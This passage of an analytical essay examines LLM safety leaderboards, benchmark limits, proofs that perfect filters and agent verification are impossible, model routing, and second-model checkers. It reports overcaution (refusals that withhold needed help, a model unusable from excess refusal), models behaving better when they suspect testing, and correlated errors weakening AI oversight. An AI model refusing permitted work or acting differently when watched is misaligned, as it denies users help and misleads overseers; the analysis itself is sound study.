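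A diversity of 0.82 corresponds to a W of 0.18, and random rankings on six tests would give about 0.17, so the six tests hardly agreed about these models. This is probably partly because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of the thousands of models on the leaderboard. When models are this close, each tends to do better on some tests and worse on others, so their order depends heavily on how the tests are weighted, however carefully the testers mark the answers.

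### When users disagree

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks language models by people's votes instead of test results. Users see two models' answers to their own prompt and pick the better one. Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this method doesn't account for who is voting. If some users want caution and others want creativity, one score may represent neither group well.

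In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) examined 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They conclude that the single ranking is largely misleading, though some of their evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Moondra and colleagues report that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, since the first would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time. That figure is based on a 50-point gap on Arena's live website in May 2026. In the ranking they fitted to their own data, the gap is 268 points, which by their conversion gives the first model a 66% chance of winning. Under the usual formula for such scores, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so the first model's chances would be 57% on the website and 82% in their data. Even a small gap can be statistically significant with enough votes.

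The paper also reports how many decisive votes cancel out because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. The abstract gives this share as nearly two-thirds, while the text gives 72.28%. Voters could still have clear preferences at either figure. If 72% of the votes cancel, half of those went to the less popular model in each pair, so the more popular model wins about 64% of the votes on average.

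The differences between languages are more striking. Moondra and colleagues fitted 388 more rankings to votes grouped by language, language family, task and combinations of these. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok 4, third overall, ranked last of 52 models among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa.

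Small groups could exaggerate such differences. The smallest had only 50 votes for 52 models, so a model might appear in only one or two comparisons, and one lucky win could move it far up the ranking. Moondra and colleagues therefore also fitted rankings to random groups of votes. The scores were much more spread out in the language groups than in the random ones, which suggests that voters who share a language agree more.

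But they do not state the size of the random groups. If the random groups were larger than the language groups, that alone would have made their scores less spread out. The groups based on task alone also had a small spread, but this may be because there were only ten of them, with an average of at least 8,900 votes each. A fair test would compare each language group with random groups of the same size, or predict votes that were not used to fit the ranking. *AFRIGUARD*, with 2,500 answers from each model, gives better evidence that the order of models can change with the language.

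### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a portfolio. In general, a portfolio is a small set of options chosen so that each use has at least one that serves it well. Their definition has two numbers:

a set is a (λ, ν)-portfolio if, for at least a share ν of users, at least one member of the set has an error of at most λ.

Meeting a stricter error limit or covering a larger share of users usually requires a larger portfolio of models. In the invented table, if each of the five categories is treated as a user and the minimum score is 80, model B alone covers all five. If the minimum is 90, none of the models covers privacy.

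Moondra and colleagues treated each Arena vote as a user and each ranking as a candidate for a set of rankings that would cover the votes. A ranking covered a vote if it gave the winning model a high enough chance of winning, and the threshold seems to have been 65%. One of their methods picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

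This comparison greatly favours the portfolio. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, even if the other four confidently predicted the opposite. Five rankings that made confident predictions at random would cover about 97% of the votes, because all five would be wrong only 1 time in 32. Two rankings would cover every vote if one were the exact reverse of the other and both had large gaps between models.

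The selected rankings give some reason to worry about this. At the 65% level, they came from votes in Thai and votes on Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions that needed specialist knowledge. The rankings covered votes in all 116 languages, which means that many of the votes they "predicted" came from people outside those groups. The votes used to measure coverage also included those used to fit the rankings.

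The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes, or that a user could tell in advance which ranking to follow. This limitation isn't evidence against portfolios in general, because a company can choose a portfolio from ordinary category scores and measure how well it works on new requests.

### What a claim to be best requires

A developer can call a model "best overall" if it has the highest score under a stated formula and its lead is larger than chance would explain, but the claim applies only to that formula. The claim is much stronger if the model scores at least as high as every rival in every category, or if it stays first under every reasonable weighting. GPT-5 led overall in *aiXamine*, but when Deniz and colleagues reweighted the scores for different kinds of customer, it lost that lead for most of them.

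Calling a model the "safest" requires more support than an overall score, because the word implies that the score reflects harm, and a mean that counts every failure equally may not. In *CAREBench*, the model that failed most often had fewer severe failures than two of the other models. Anyone who calls a model the safest should also report how often it refuses harmless requests.

A model that is "best in category" has the highest score on one set of items. This is useful to someone who needs exactly what that category tests, if the lead remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of models and categories compared. A model can be ranked "safest model" or "best in category" and still be inadequate.

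### What to publish beside the mean

A leaderboard can give readers most of what they need by publishing each model's score in every category, the number of items in each category, and the result for each item. Readers can then apply their own weights and minimum scores. Beside each mean, the leaderboard should show the model's lowest category score and whether another model scores at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. It can also state how much the weights would have to change for another model to take the lead. The entry for Model C could read: mean 89.4, lowest score 55 (privacy), behind B if privacy's weight exceeds 21.6%.

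Test makers can check how fragile their ranking is before they publish it. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package, measures a test suite's diversity and its sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

The leaderboard should also show how uncertain the ranking is. Error bars on each score don't show this well, because the top model has the highest score among many, and some of its success is likely to be luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery* tested this on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the prompts were redrawn, the model with the highest score was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the test. The paper recommends publishing a set of plausible winners, built to contain the best model at least 95% of the time.

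*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) similarly argues for reporting ranks as intervals, such as "between second and sixth". The intervals show which places are secure, but so far the method applies only to individual benchmarks, not to a mean over several.

Even a certain lead may be too small to matter. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, therefore suggests stating in advance what is being compared and how large a difference would be useful in practice. In three sets of agent tests, the data were often insufficient to determine which of two closely ranked systems was better. A leaderboard could list such systems as tied.

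## Whether a universally safe model is possible

A leaderboard can show which of the tested models did best, but not that any of them is universally safe, meaning acceptable in every use, tested or not. Three claims about universal safety are easy to confuse:

- Nobody has shown that any model is universally safe.
- No finite test could show it.
- No such model can exist.

Almost certainly, nobody has shown that any model is universally safe, because no test suite covers every use and even the best models fail some tests. The other two claims need more argument.

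### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and fails none. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Statisticians generalise this as the rule of three: after n prompts with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million prompts with no failures.

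The limit is weaker for any single category. If the 1,000 prompts are split equally among ten categories, each category has only 100, and the model's failure rate in that category could be as high as 3%.

The rule also assumes that the tester draws the prompts at random from the requests that users will send, but an attacker's requests are not random. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) calculate a minimum average loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, the attackers' success rate and the least damage a successful attack does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed and each success does at least $1 million of damage, the average loss is at least $5 per use, however rarely the model fails with ordinary users.

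Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it would with real users.

### What safety tests leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for predefined risks, and just two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen ones. About 68% used isolated single exchanges, which can't reveal problems that develop over a long conversation. 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which give a crude joke the same weight as instructions for a weapon.

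Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often the subject comes up in real use. They did this with results from the 2024 version of AIR-BENCH and a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat. The table shows the calculation for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

| Category | Test prompts not refused | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per million requests |
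|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0% | 0.05% | 0 |
| Hate and toxicity | 6.7% | 0.14% | 94 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.3% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 17.4% | 5.93% | 10,300 |

The model did about equally well on violence and sexual content, but the estimate for sexual content is more than eight times the estimate for violence because users ask about sexual content more often. Both estimates are rough because a typical real request about violence is probably less dangerous than a test prompt, and WildChat may not represent all users.

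The zero failure rate for self-harm is misleading. Judging by the published scores, that category had about 90 prompts, so by the rule of three the model's true failure rate could be as high as 3.3%. That would mean up to 17 failures per million requests, and a failure on self-harm may do far more damage than one on sexual content.

Yu and colleagues also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use, and adding a safety margin for what the test left out. This is a sensible precaution, but the failure rate is not always a lower bound. Test makers often choose harder prompts than most users send, so a model can fail less often in real use than in the test.

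### Why testing cannot rule out every failure

Two AI agents could behave identically except in one rare situation, where one of them runs a dangerous program. A tester who never tries that situation will get the same results from both. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses this to prove that a tester who can only run an agent may have to try every situation the agent could reach before declaring it safe. An agent whose memory held just 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different memories. That number is finite, so testing could settle the question in principle, but nobody could ever finish the test.

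Being able to read the agent's full description does not help a tester much in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

Some facts about a system's behaviour can be proved from its design. For example, anyone who reads a two-line program that prints one fixed sentence can see that it will never print anything else. But nobody has a proof of this kind that a large language model is safe in every use.

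### The argument that no such model can exist

The argument for impossibility has four premises:

1. Every model tested so far fails somewhere.
2. The categories pull against each other, because refusing more requests reduces harm and help together.
3. People, laws and settings disagree about what is safe.
4. The list of possible harms has no end, so some categories always remain untested.

The failures of current models are the weakest of these grounds, because they are evidence only about current models. GPT-5.5, for example, failed far fewer of the child-safety prompts in *CAREBench* than GPT-5.4 did. That improvement may not continue, but anyone who thinks a safe model is impossible needs a reason why failures can't fall to an acceptable level.

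Whether a model "fails" also depends on the minimum standard it must meet. Probably no useful model will meet a standard that forbids every harmful mistake. Safety engineers in other fields usually set a limit on how likely a dangerous failure may be, as Yu and colleagues describe, rather than requiring that none ever happen. A model could stay within such a limit and still fail occasionally.

### A model that refuses everything

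A program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" never explains how to make a weapon, reveals an address or insults anyone. If safety only means not producing harmful text, this program is universally safe, and the claim that no universally safe model can exist is false. The claim is only worth discussing if the model must also be useful, for example by answering at least 95% of harmless requests.

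The program may not even be safe, because a refusal can do harm. A parent whose child has swallowed a bottle of pills needs to be told to call for emergency help. Amer and colleagues argue that a filter can likewise withhold a warning, a remedy or an unfamiliar idea that someone needs to recognise a security flaw. They present these as possibilities, not as observed effects of a particular filter, but *IatroBench* found harm of this kind in models' medical answers.

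The harm a refusal does depends on what the person would do without the model. A parent who gets a refusal and immediately phones a doctor loses only a few seconds. The same refusal could be fatal if a hospital had replaced its telephone advice line with the model.

A useful model must therefore refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Changing its refusal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A model can reduce both if it has a higher d′, which measures how well it tells the two kinds of request apart. It would need a d′ of about 4.7 to refuse 99% of harmful requests and answer 99% of harmless ones. The models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study averaged about 2.4, which is enough for only about 88% on both. The gap is large, but it is mathematically possible for a future model to close it.

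Even a model with better judgment can't distinguish between identical requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, and ten of them intend to hurt themselves. The model can't refuse those ten and answer the other 990 unless it knows something else about them, such as what they said earlier in the conversation. It may find one reply that is acceptable for everyone, perhaps by explaining when an overdose needs emergency treatment and where to get help. But if the minimum standard requires a full answer for the 990 and a refusal for the ten, no model can meet it from the question alone.

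### Why no filter can be perfect

There is also a mathematical argument that some filters must make mistakes. Amer and colleagues proved that, for a model that can produce every possible finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the rule defining what is forbidden is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks it.

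A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because a program can search for them. A ban on any program that would delete a user's files is not:

1. Take any program and ask whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program.
2. Write a second program that simulates the first one and deletes the user's files if the simulation finishes.
3. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes.
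4. A perfect guard could tell whether the second program was harmful, and so whether the first one would finish. Since no algorithm can do that, there is no perfect guard.

For a rule like this, any guard that blocks every harmful output must also block infinitely many harmless ones, even if the guard is itself a language model.

Amer and colleagues explain that real systems can avoid the theorem's limits. A model with a maximum output length can produce only a finite number of texts, so a perfect guard exists in principle. It could be an enormous list of the texts to block, although no general method can compile such a list for every length.

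The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard makes mistakes in practice. Suppose a finite set of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a model writes. A guard that passed the harmless texts in this set and blocked everything else would never let a harmful text through and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. Such a guard exists for any rule, but someone would still have to work out which texts in the set are harmless.

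Controlling what a program does is sometimes easier than predicting it. A monitor that checks every command before it runs, and can block it, can perfectly enforce a rule against deleting files without predicting whether the program will ever try to delete one.

Franco and Gershenson find a similar limit for agents that can run programs. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. This rules out a general safety checker, but some agents are still safe in this sense, such as those that cannot run programs at all.

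### One model under many local rules

Safety also depends on whose interests count. In Franco and Gershenson's example, Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but not her. Alice and Bob may also agree that another program is safe because neither notices that it harms Eve. People also disagree about how toxic a text is. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did.

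One reply is that a single model could follow whatever policy applies where people use it. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in content moderation by giving more than 20 models the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. Each set allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid. The rules for shopping reviews, for example, forbade all insults, while those for esports chat forbade only insults about gender.

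The table gives four of the models' F1 scores, which fall with both missed violations and false flags.

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News livestream comments | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Esports live chat | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Shopping reviews | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Coding discussion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

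Claude Sonnet 4 led in two settings, while Gemini and Qwen each led in one. Gemini's and Qwen's leads over Claude were less than 0.01, so they could easily be due to chance. The differences between settings were much larger. All four models scored at least 0.76 on shopping reviews, and none reached 0.50 on coding discussion.

Part of this difference may come from how many texts broke each set of rules. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts broke the rules, but 0.33 if a fifth did. These proportions don't explain the whole problem, because models also flagged many texts that the rules allowed. On average across the four settings, only 44% of the texts that DeepSeek-v3.1 flagged were real violations. The news rules allowed insults, but GPT-4o mini flagged one with the incorrect explanation that the rules did not permit it. Dong and colleagues think that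 models follow their safety training when it conflicts with the rules they are given.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B gave no usable answer for about 94% of the texts in three of the four settings and for 33% in the fourth, coding discussion, so Dong and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. A company whose moderators need to process offensive text could not use this model, however cautious it is.

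Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03 overall and by 0.07 in coding discussion, so the weakness seems to come partly from how the models were instructed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow local rules better. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1 may be a little too high, because both were among the three models that first labelled the texts, with people settling the cases where all three disagreed.

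These results show that the models were bad at following changing rules, not that a model could never do it well. But even a model that followed every local policy perfectly would not satisfy everyone. A government might require chatbots to refuse questions about a banned religion, while human rights groups would consider that refusal harmful. If one party will accept only an answer to a request and another will accept only a refusal, no model or human adviser can satisfy both.

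### Harms that nobody has listed

New laws, technologies and uses create risks that earlier test makers did not consider. AIR-BENCH 2024 compared its risk categories with those of three earlier benchmarks and found that the most comprehensive one covered only 71% of them. The earlier benchmarks had missed automated decision-making, for example, on which even Claude Haiku 4.5 later did badly. Franco and Gershenson point out that combining systems can also create new risks, because agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together.

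Yu and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify all safety requirements in advance. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that a test has covered everything, but a model may still be safe in categories that nobody has tested. For example, a model that has learned not to help with fraud may also refuse to help with a kind of fraud that did not exist during its training. Some models may deal well with harms that nobody has thought of yet, but we would not know which ones until someone identified those harms and tested for them.

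### The no-free-lunch theorems

The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning seem to offer a shorter proof that no model can be universally safe. In one version, every learning method is right 50% of the time on average when it sorts new cases into two groups. If this applied to harmful and harmless requests, no method could produce a model that did better than chance everywhere.

But the average treats all possible problems as equally likely. Most of these problems have no pattern, so past examples give no information about new cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how strange this assumption is with the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under the assumption, the sky is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

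David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, describes the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for comparing methods, not a claim about the world (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). The theorems do mean that a method can do better than chance only if it suits the problems it is applied to. Knowing that real problems are not all equally likely doesn't show which method suits them.

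*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that many real problems share a feature that random data lacks. Real data usually contains patterns, so it can be described much more briefly than by listing it all. In the paper's experiments, networks designed for images could also learn from tables of unrelated data, such as records of airline delays. Language models, including GPT-3, assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones. A single type of model can therefore learn many kinds of real problem, although these experiments did not involve safety.

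*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) presents a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that does not depend on averaging. In this version, every learner fails on some tasks that other learners can master. The tasks involve predicting streams of 0s and 1s, and the ones a particular learner fails on may be of no interest to anyone, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that is good at every task people care about. The theorem also concerns how well a method learns from data, not whether a finished model will resist a jailbreak, which Goldblum and colleagues note is a separate question.

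### Which claims survive

Nobody has shown that any model is universally safe, and testing alone can't show it for a system as complex as a modern language model. The evidence also doesn't show that such a model is impossible, unless "safe" means something stricter than meeting an acceptable standard. No filter can perfectly enforce an undecidable rule on unlimited outputs, and no model can satisfy people who demand opposite responses to the same request. But a useful model could still meet a stated minimum standard in every category of error and harm without contradicting either result.

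Developers can make narrower claims that tests support. Amer and colleagues recommend stating the error rate that a rule allows, the kind of use it covers and the kind of attacker it assumes. For example, a company might check 3,000 randomly chosen English customer-service conversations, none involving deliberate attacks, and find no privacy failures. It could say with 95% confidence that the model leaks private information in fewer than about 0.1% of such conversations. A buyer who needed the model for medical advice in Hausa would know that the result did not apply.

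## Choosing a model when none leads everywhere

Category scores can help narrow the choice, even though published tests rarely match a buyer's use exactly. The buyer can drop any model that another matches in every category and beats in at least one, and set minimum scores where failure is intolerable. The buyer can then weight the categories by how often each kind of request occurs and how bad a failure would be, and test the finalists on the intended use.

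### From four models to one

Suppose a payroll service and a student helpline are each choosing among the four invented models. Both can drop D at once, because A and C dominate it. (If price matters, it should count as another category, since D might be worth keeping if it cost much less.)

Minimum scores are for failures that good results elsewhere can't make up for. The helpline might require 95% on self-harm, which rules out B. The payroll service might require 80% on privacy, which rules out A and C. An organisation that required both would have no model left. It could add its own safeguard, combine models or keep AI away from those requests, but lowering the minimum until some model passed would mean accepting the failures the minimum was meant to rule out.

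A score above the minimum may not be enough if the test was small. If C's 99% on self-harm came from 100 prompts, its true rate could be slightly below 95%.

If neither organisation sets a minimum, each can compare the models by the share of risky requests that they would fail:

expected failures = sum over categories of (share of risky requests × failure rate).

The table gives failure rates in percent. At the payroll service, 60% of risky requests concern privacy and 10% concern each of the other categories. At the helpline, 60% concern self-harm and 10% concern each of the others.

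| Model (invented) | Self-harm | Privacy | Professional advice | Hate speech | Misinformation | Payroll service | Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 25.9 | 6.9 |
| B | 8 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| C | 1 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 27.8 | 5.8 |

For example, B's figure for the payroll service is 0.6 × 15 + 0.1 × (8 + 14 + 9 + 10) = 13.1%. The payroll service should choose B, which fails less than half as often as C, and the helpline should choose C.

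These figures weight all failures equally. Suppose a privacy failure at the helpline does s times as much harm as any other failure. B's total harm is then 8.1 + 1.5s and C's is 1.3 + 4.5s, so B is better if s is above about 2.3, even though only one risky request in ten concerns privacy. An organisation can estimate how often each kind of request occurs from its own records, but it has to judge how severe each kind of failure is. If it is unsure, it can check whether the same model has the lowest total harm under several plausible sets of weights.

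### When cost or speed should decide

At the helpline, A fails 6.9% of risky requests and C fails 5.8%. With 100 separate prompts per category, the standard error of this gap is about 1.3 points, so the scores don't show which model is safer. Even if the gap is real, A fails only about one more risky request in every 100. The extra failures may be acceptable if they are tactless remarks and A costs half as much, but not if they could contribute to a suicide.

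Real models can be just as close. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models 294 questions on tasks such as coding, mathematics and using tools. Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. Claude Opus 5 led with 245, and six other models were within nine questions of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was one question behind, at 15% of Opus 5's list price. Repeating the test with identical settings changed 5.4% of the individual results, so a one-question lead doesn't show that one model is better than another.

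Speed can differ even more than price. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated response times on a test of tool use. Qwen3-Thinking and GLM-4.6 had similar accuracy and cost, but one took about 262 seconds and the other about 32.

### Testing the finalists

The buyer should test the finalists with its own system prompt, filters and languages, on requests like those its users will send. A model that did well on a published test may do worse on kinds of harm that the test left out.

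In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) used HELM Safety's published HarmBench results, which cover 44 models and seven categories of harm, to test how well a choice between two models carries over to new categories. For each pair, they picked the model that did less harm in some of the categories and checked it on the rest. On average, the pick gave harmful answers 4.5 points more often than the better model of the pair in those remaining categories. When they checked the pick on new requests from the same categories instead, the gap was only 0.3 points. Copyright requests caused much of the larger gap, so it may be smaller for a buyer who doesn't care about copyright.

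The buyer's test should also include harmless requests, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused them at 1.62 times the median rate.

### One model or two

The payroll service's best single model is B, but C is better at everything except privacy. A router could send privacy requests to B and all others to C. If it always sent requests to the right model, the service would fail 9.8% of risky requests, compared with 13.1% for B alone.

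A real router will sometimes pick the wrong model. If it misrouted every request, C would handle privacy and B everything else, and the service would fail 31.1%. If it misroutes a share m of requests in every category, then

failure rate = 9.8% + 21.3% × m.

This reaches 13.1% when m is about 15.5%. A router that makes more mistakes than that is worse than using B for everything.

Sending a privacy request to C raises its chance of failure by 30 percentage points, while sending any other request to B raises it by about 8 points on average. The router should therefore choose B when it is unsure whether a request involves privacy. If no privacy request reached C, the router would do at least as well as B alone, no matter how many other requests it sent to B.

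A router also can't fix a weakness that all its models share, so for each kind of request, the service needs at least one model that handles it well. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 95%.

### How much real routers gain

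Real routers usually gain little over the best single model. Li and colleagues tested routers on 13 leading models and ten test sets. The best router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, in relative terms (a score of 50% would become 52%). One router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. But several routers did not beat GPT-5, and a commercial one from OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models.

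*RouterArena* (2025) ranked OpenAI's router for GPT-5 seventh in a comparison that included cost among its measures. It attributed the ranking to the small set of models the router could choose from.

Newer designs do not seem to have solved the problem. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. Training eight of the methods on about ten times as much data, with other improvements, added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, not which one will answer a particular question correctly.

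The gap to a perfect router also makes routing look more promising than it is. A perfect router is given the correct answers before it chooses, so its score includes every lucky guess. If eight models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right about 90% of the time, but no real router could identify which one.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested routers, which pick a model for each question, using eight small open models on four tests. On MMLU, the best single model was right 60.7% of the time, and a perfect router would have been right 91.3% of the time. The best real router beat the best single model by only 2.3 percentage points. Across the four tests, the best routers achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gain a perfect router would have made.

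A simple rule may provide most of the benefit of routing. Lee assigned each combination of task type and language to one fixed model, taking cost into account. These assignments answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33, while Opus 5 answered 245 for $7.69. A perfect router would have answered 274. But Lee chose the assignments using the same questions, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

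These studies mostly measure accuracy. Safety routing has a different problem, which is that new kinds of harm keep appearing. Bhatti and Vaddina found that on categories a safety router had seen in training, it reduced harmful answers by 1.5 to 3.6 points compared with the best single model, even when they chose that model with hindsight. But on new categories, the router sent every request to the model a buyer would have chosen anyway in 82% to 91% of trials.

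Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained five small specialist moderation models for areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm, and a router to choose among them. On familiar data, the system was right 89.2% of the time, the same as the best single model they had trained. On two unfamiliar data sets, it was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the best single model, but the two had almost the same F1 for unsafe content (66.3% and 66.1%). The unfamiliar data came from new sources but not necessarily from new categories of harm, which may explain why routing did better here than in Bhatti and Vaddina's trials.

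Some reported gains from routing are measured against random choice, an easier baseline than the best single model. The security-aware router in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) closed 60.9% of the gap between random choice and a perfect router, compared with 48.0% for the best rival router. The gain over the best single model matters more, because a buyer would not choose a model at random.

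For the payroll service, the evidence supports trying a fixed rule that sends privacy requests to B, because that category is easy to name and the gap between B and C is large. The same evidence gives little reason to expect a router could pick the safer model for each request.

### A second model as a check

Instead of dividing the requests, an organisation could have a second model check the first one's answers. Suppose the first model fails on 10% of requests and the second misses 10% of failures. If the two models' failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of requests will end in an undetected failure. The real share is probably higher, because a question that confuses one model often confuses the other.

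If each model fails on a share p of requests and their failures have a correlation of r, then

share on which both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two models each fail on 10% of requests, both fail on 1% of requests when the correlation between their failures is 0, 2.8% when it is 0.2, and 6.4% when it is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, the second model catches only about a third of the first one's failures.

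Leading models' errors can be correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

On pairs of answers that differed in safety, the correlation was 0.60. The three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Some of these shared errors may come from faulty or disputed labels.

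Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. A shared error is harder to notice because the two answers agree.

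More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. As models improve, a second one may therefore be less useful for catching the mistakes the first still makes.

A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the correct answer, but the models that had it were often outvoted.

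### Choosing the checker

A different model is usually a better checker than a second copy of the same one. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52% of the defects they found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

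Choosing a model from another company may help only a little more than choosing another from the same company. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on a mixed set of questions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models.

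Leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% without the small models.

A checker can also block harmless answers. If each of two models wrongly rejects 5% of them, requiring both to approve will block between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they reject the same ones.

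An organisation can find out how well a pair of models works by collecting the first model's failures on a test and counting how many the second catches, without estimating the correlation. If the first model fails on 10% of requests and the second catches 40% of those failures, 6% of all requests end in an uncaught failure.

### Products that already combine models

Some products sold under one model's name use several models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers (distillation). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have safeguards that pass some higher-risk requests to a less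 capable model or block them.

A score for such a product may therefore describe a system rather than a single model. Anthropic ran its own hacking tests of Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The results measure how well the classifiers kept Fable 5 from helping with hacking, but not how Opus 4.8 would have responded to a user.

The average can also mislead a specialist buyer. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to another model. But at launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biology laboratory would have paid for Fable 5 and mostly used the older model.

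According to WinBuzzer (2026), Fable 5's safeguards at first altered its answers to suspected distillation requests without notice to users. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations. Anthropic apologised and said it would instead send those requests to Opus 4.8 and make the switch visible.

A buyer should test the product through the same app or API it will use, and record which model answered each request if the provider shows this.

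### Testing again after updates

A product can change while its name stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described a system that sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Results from a June biology test of Fable 5 may therefore reflect a different combination of models.

Providers do not announce every change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 online model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers watched for shifts in the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. Many of these changes may have been too small for users to notice, but a buyer can't know that without testing.

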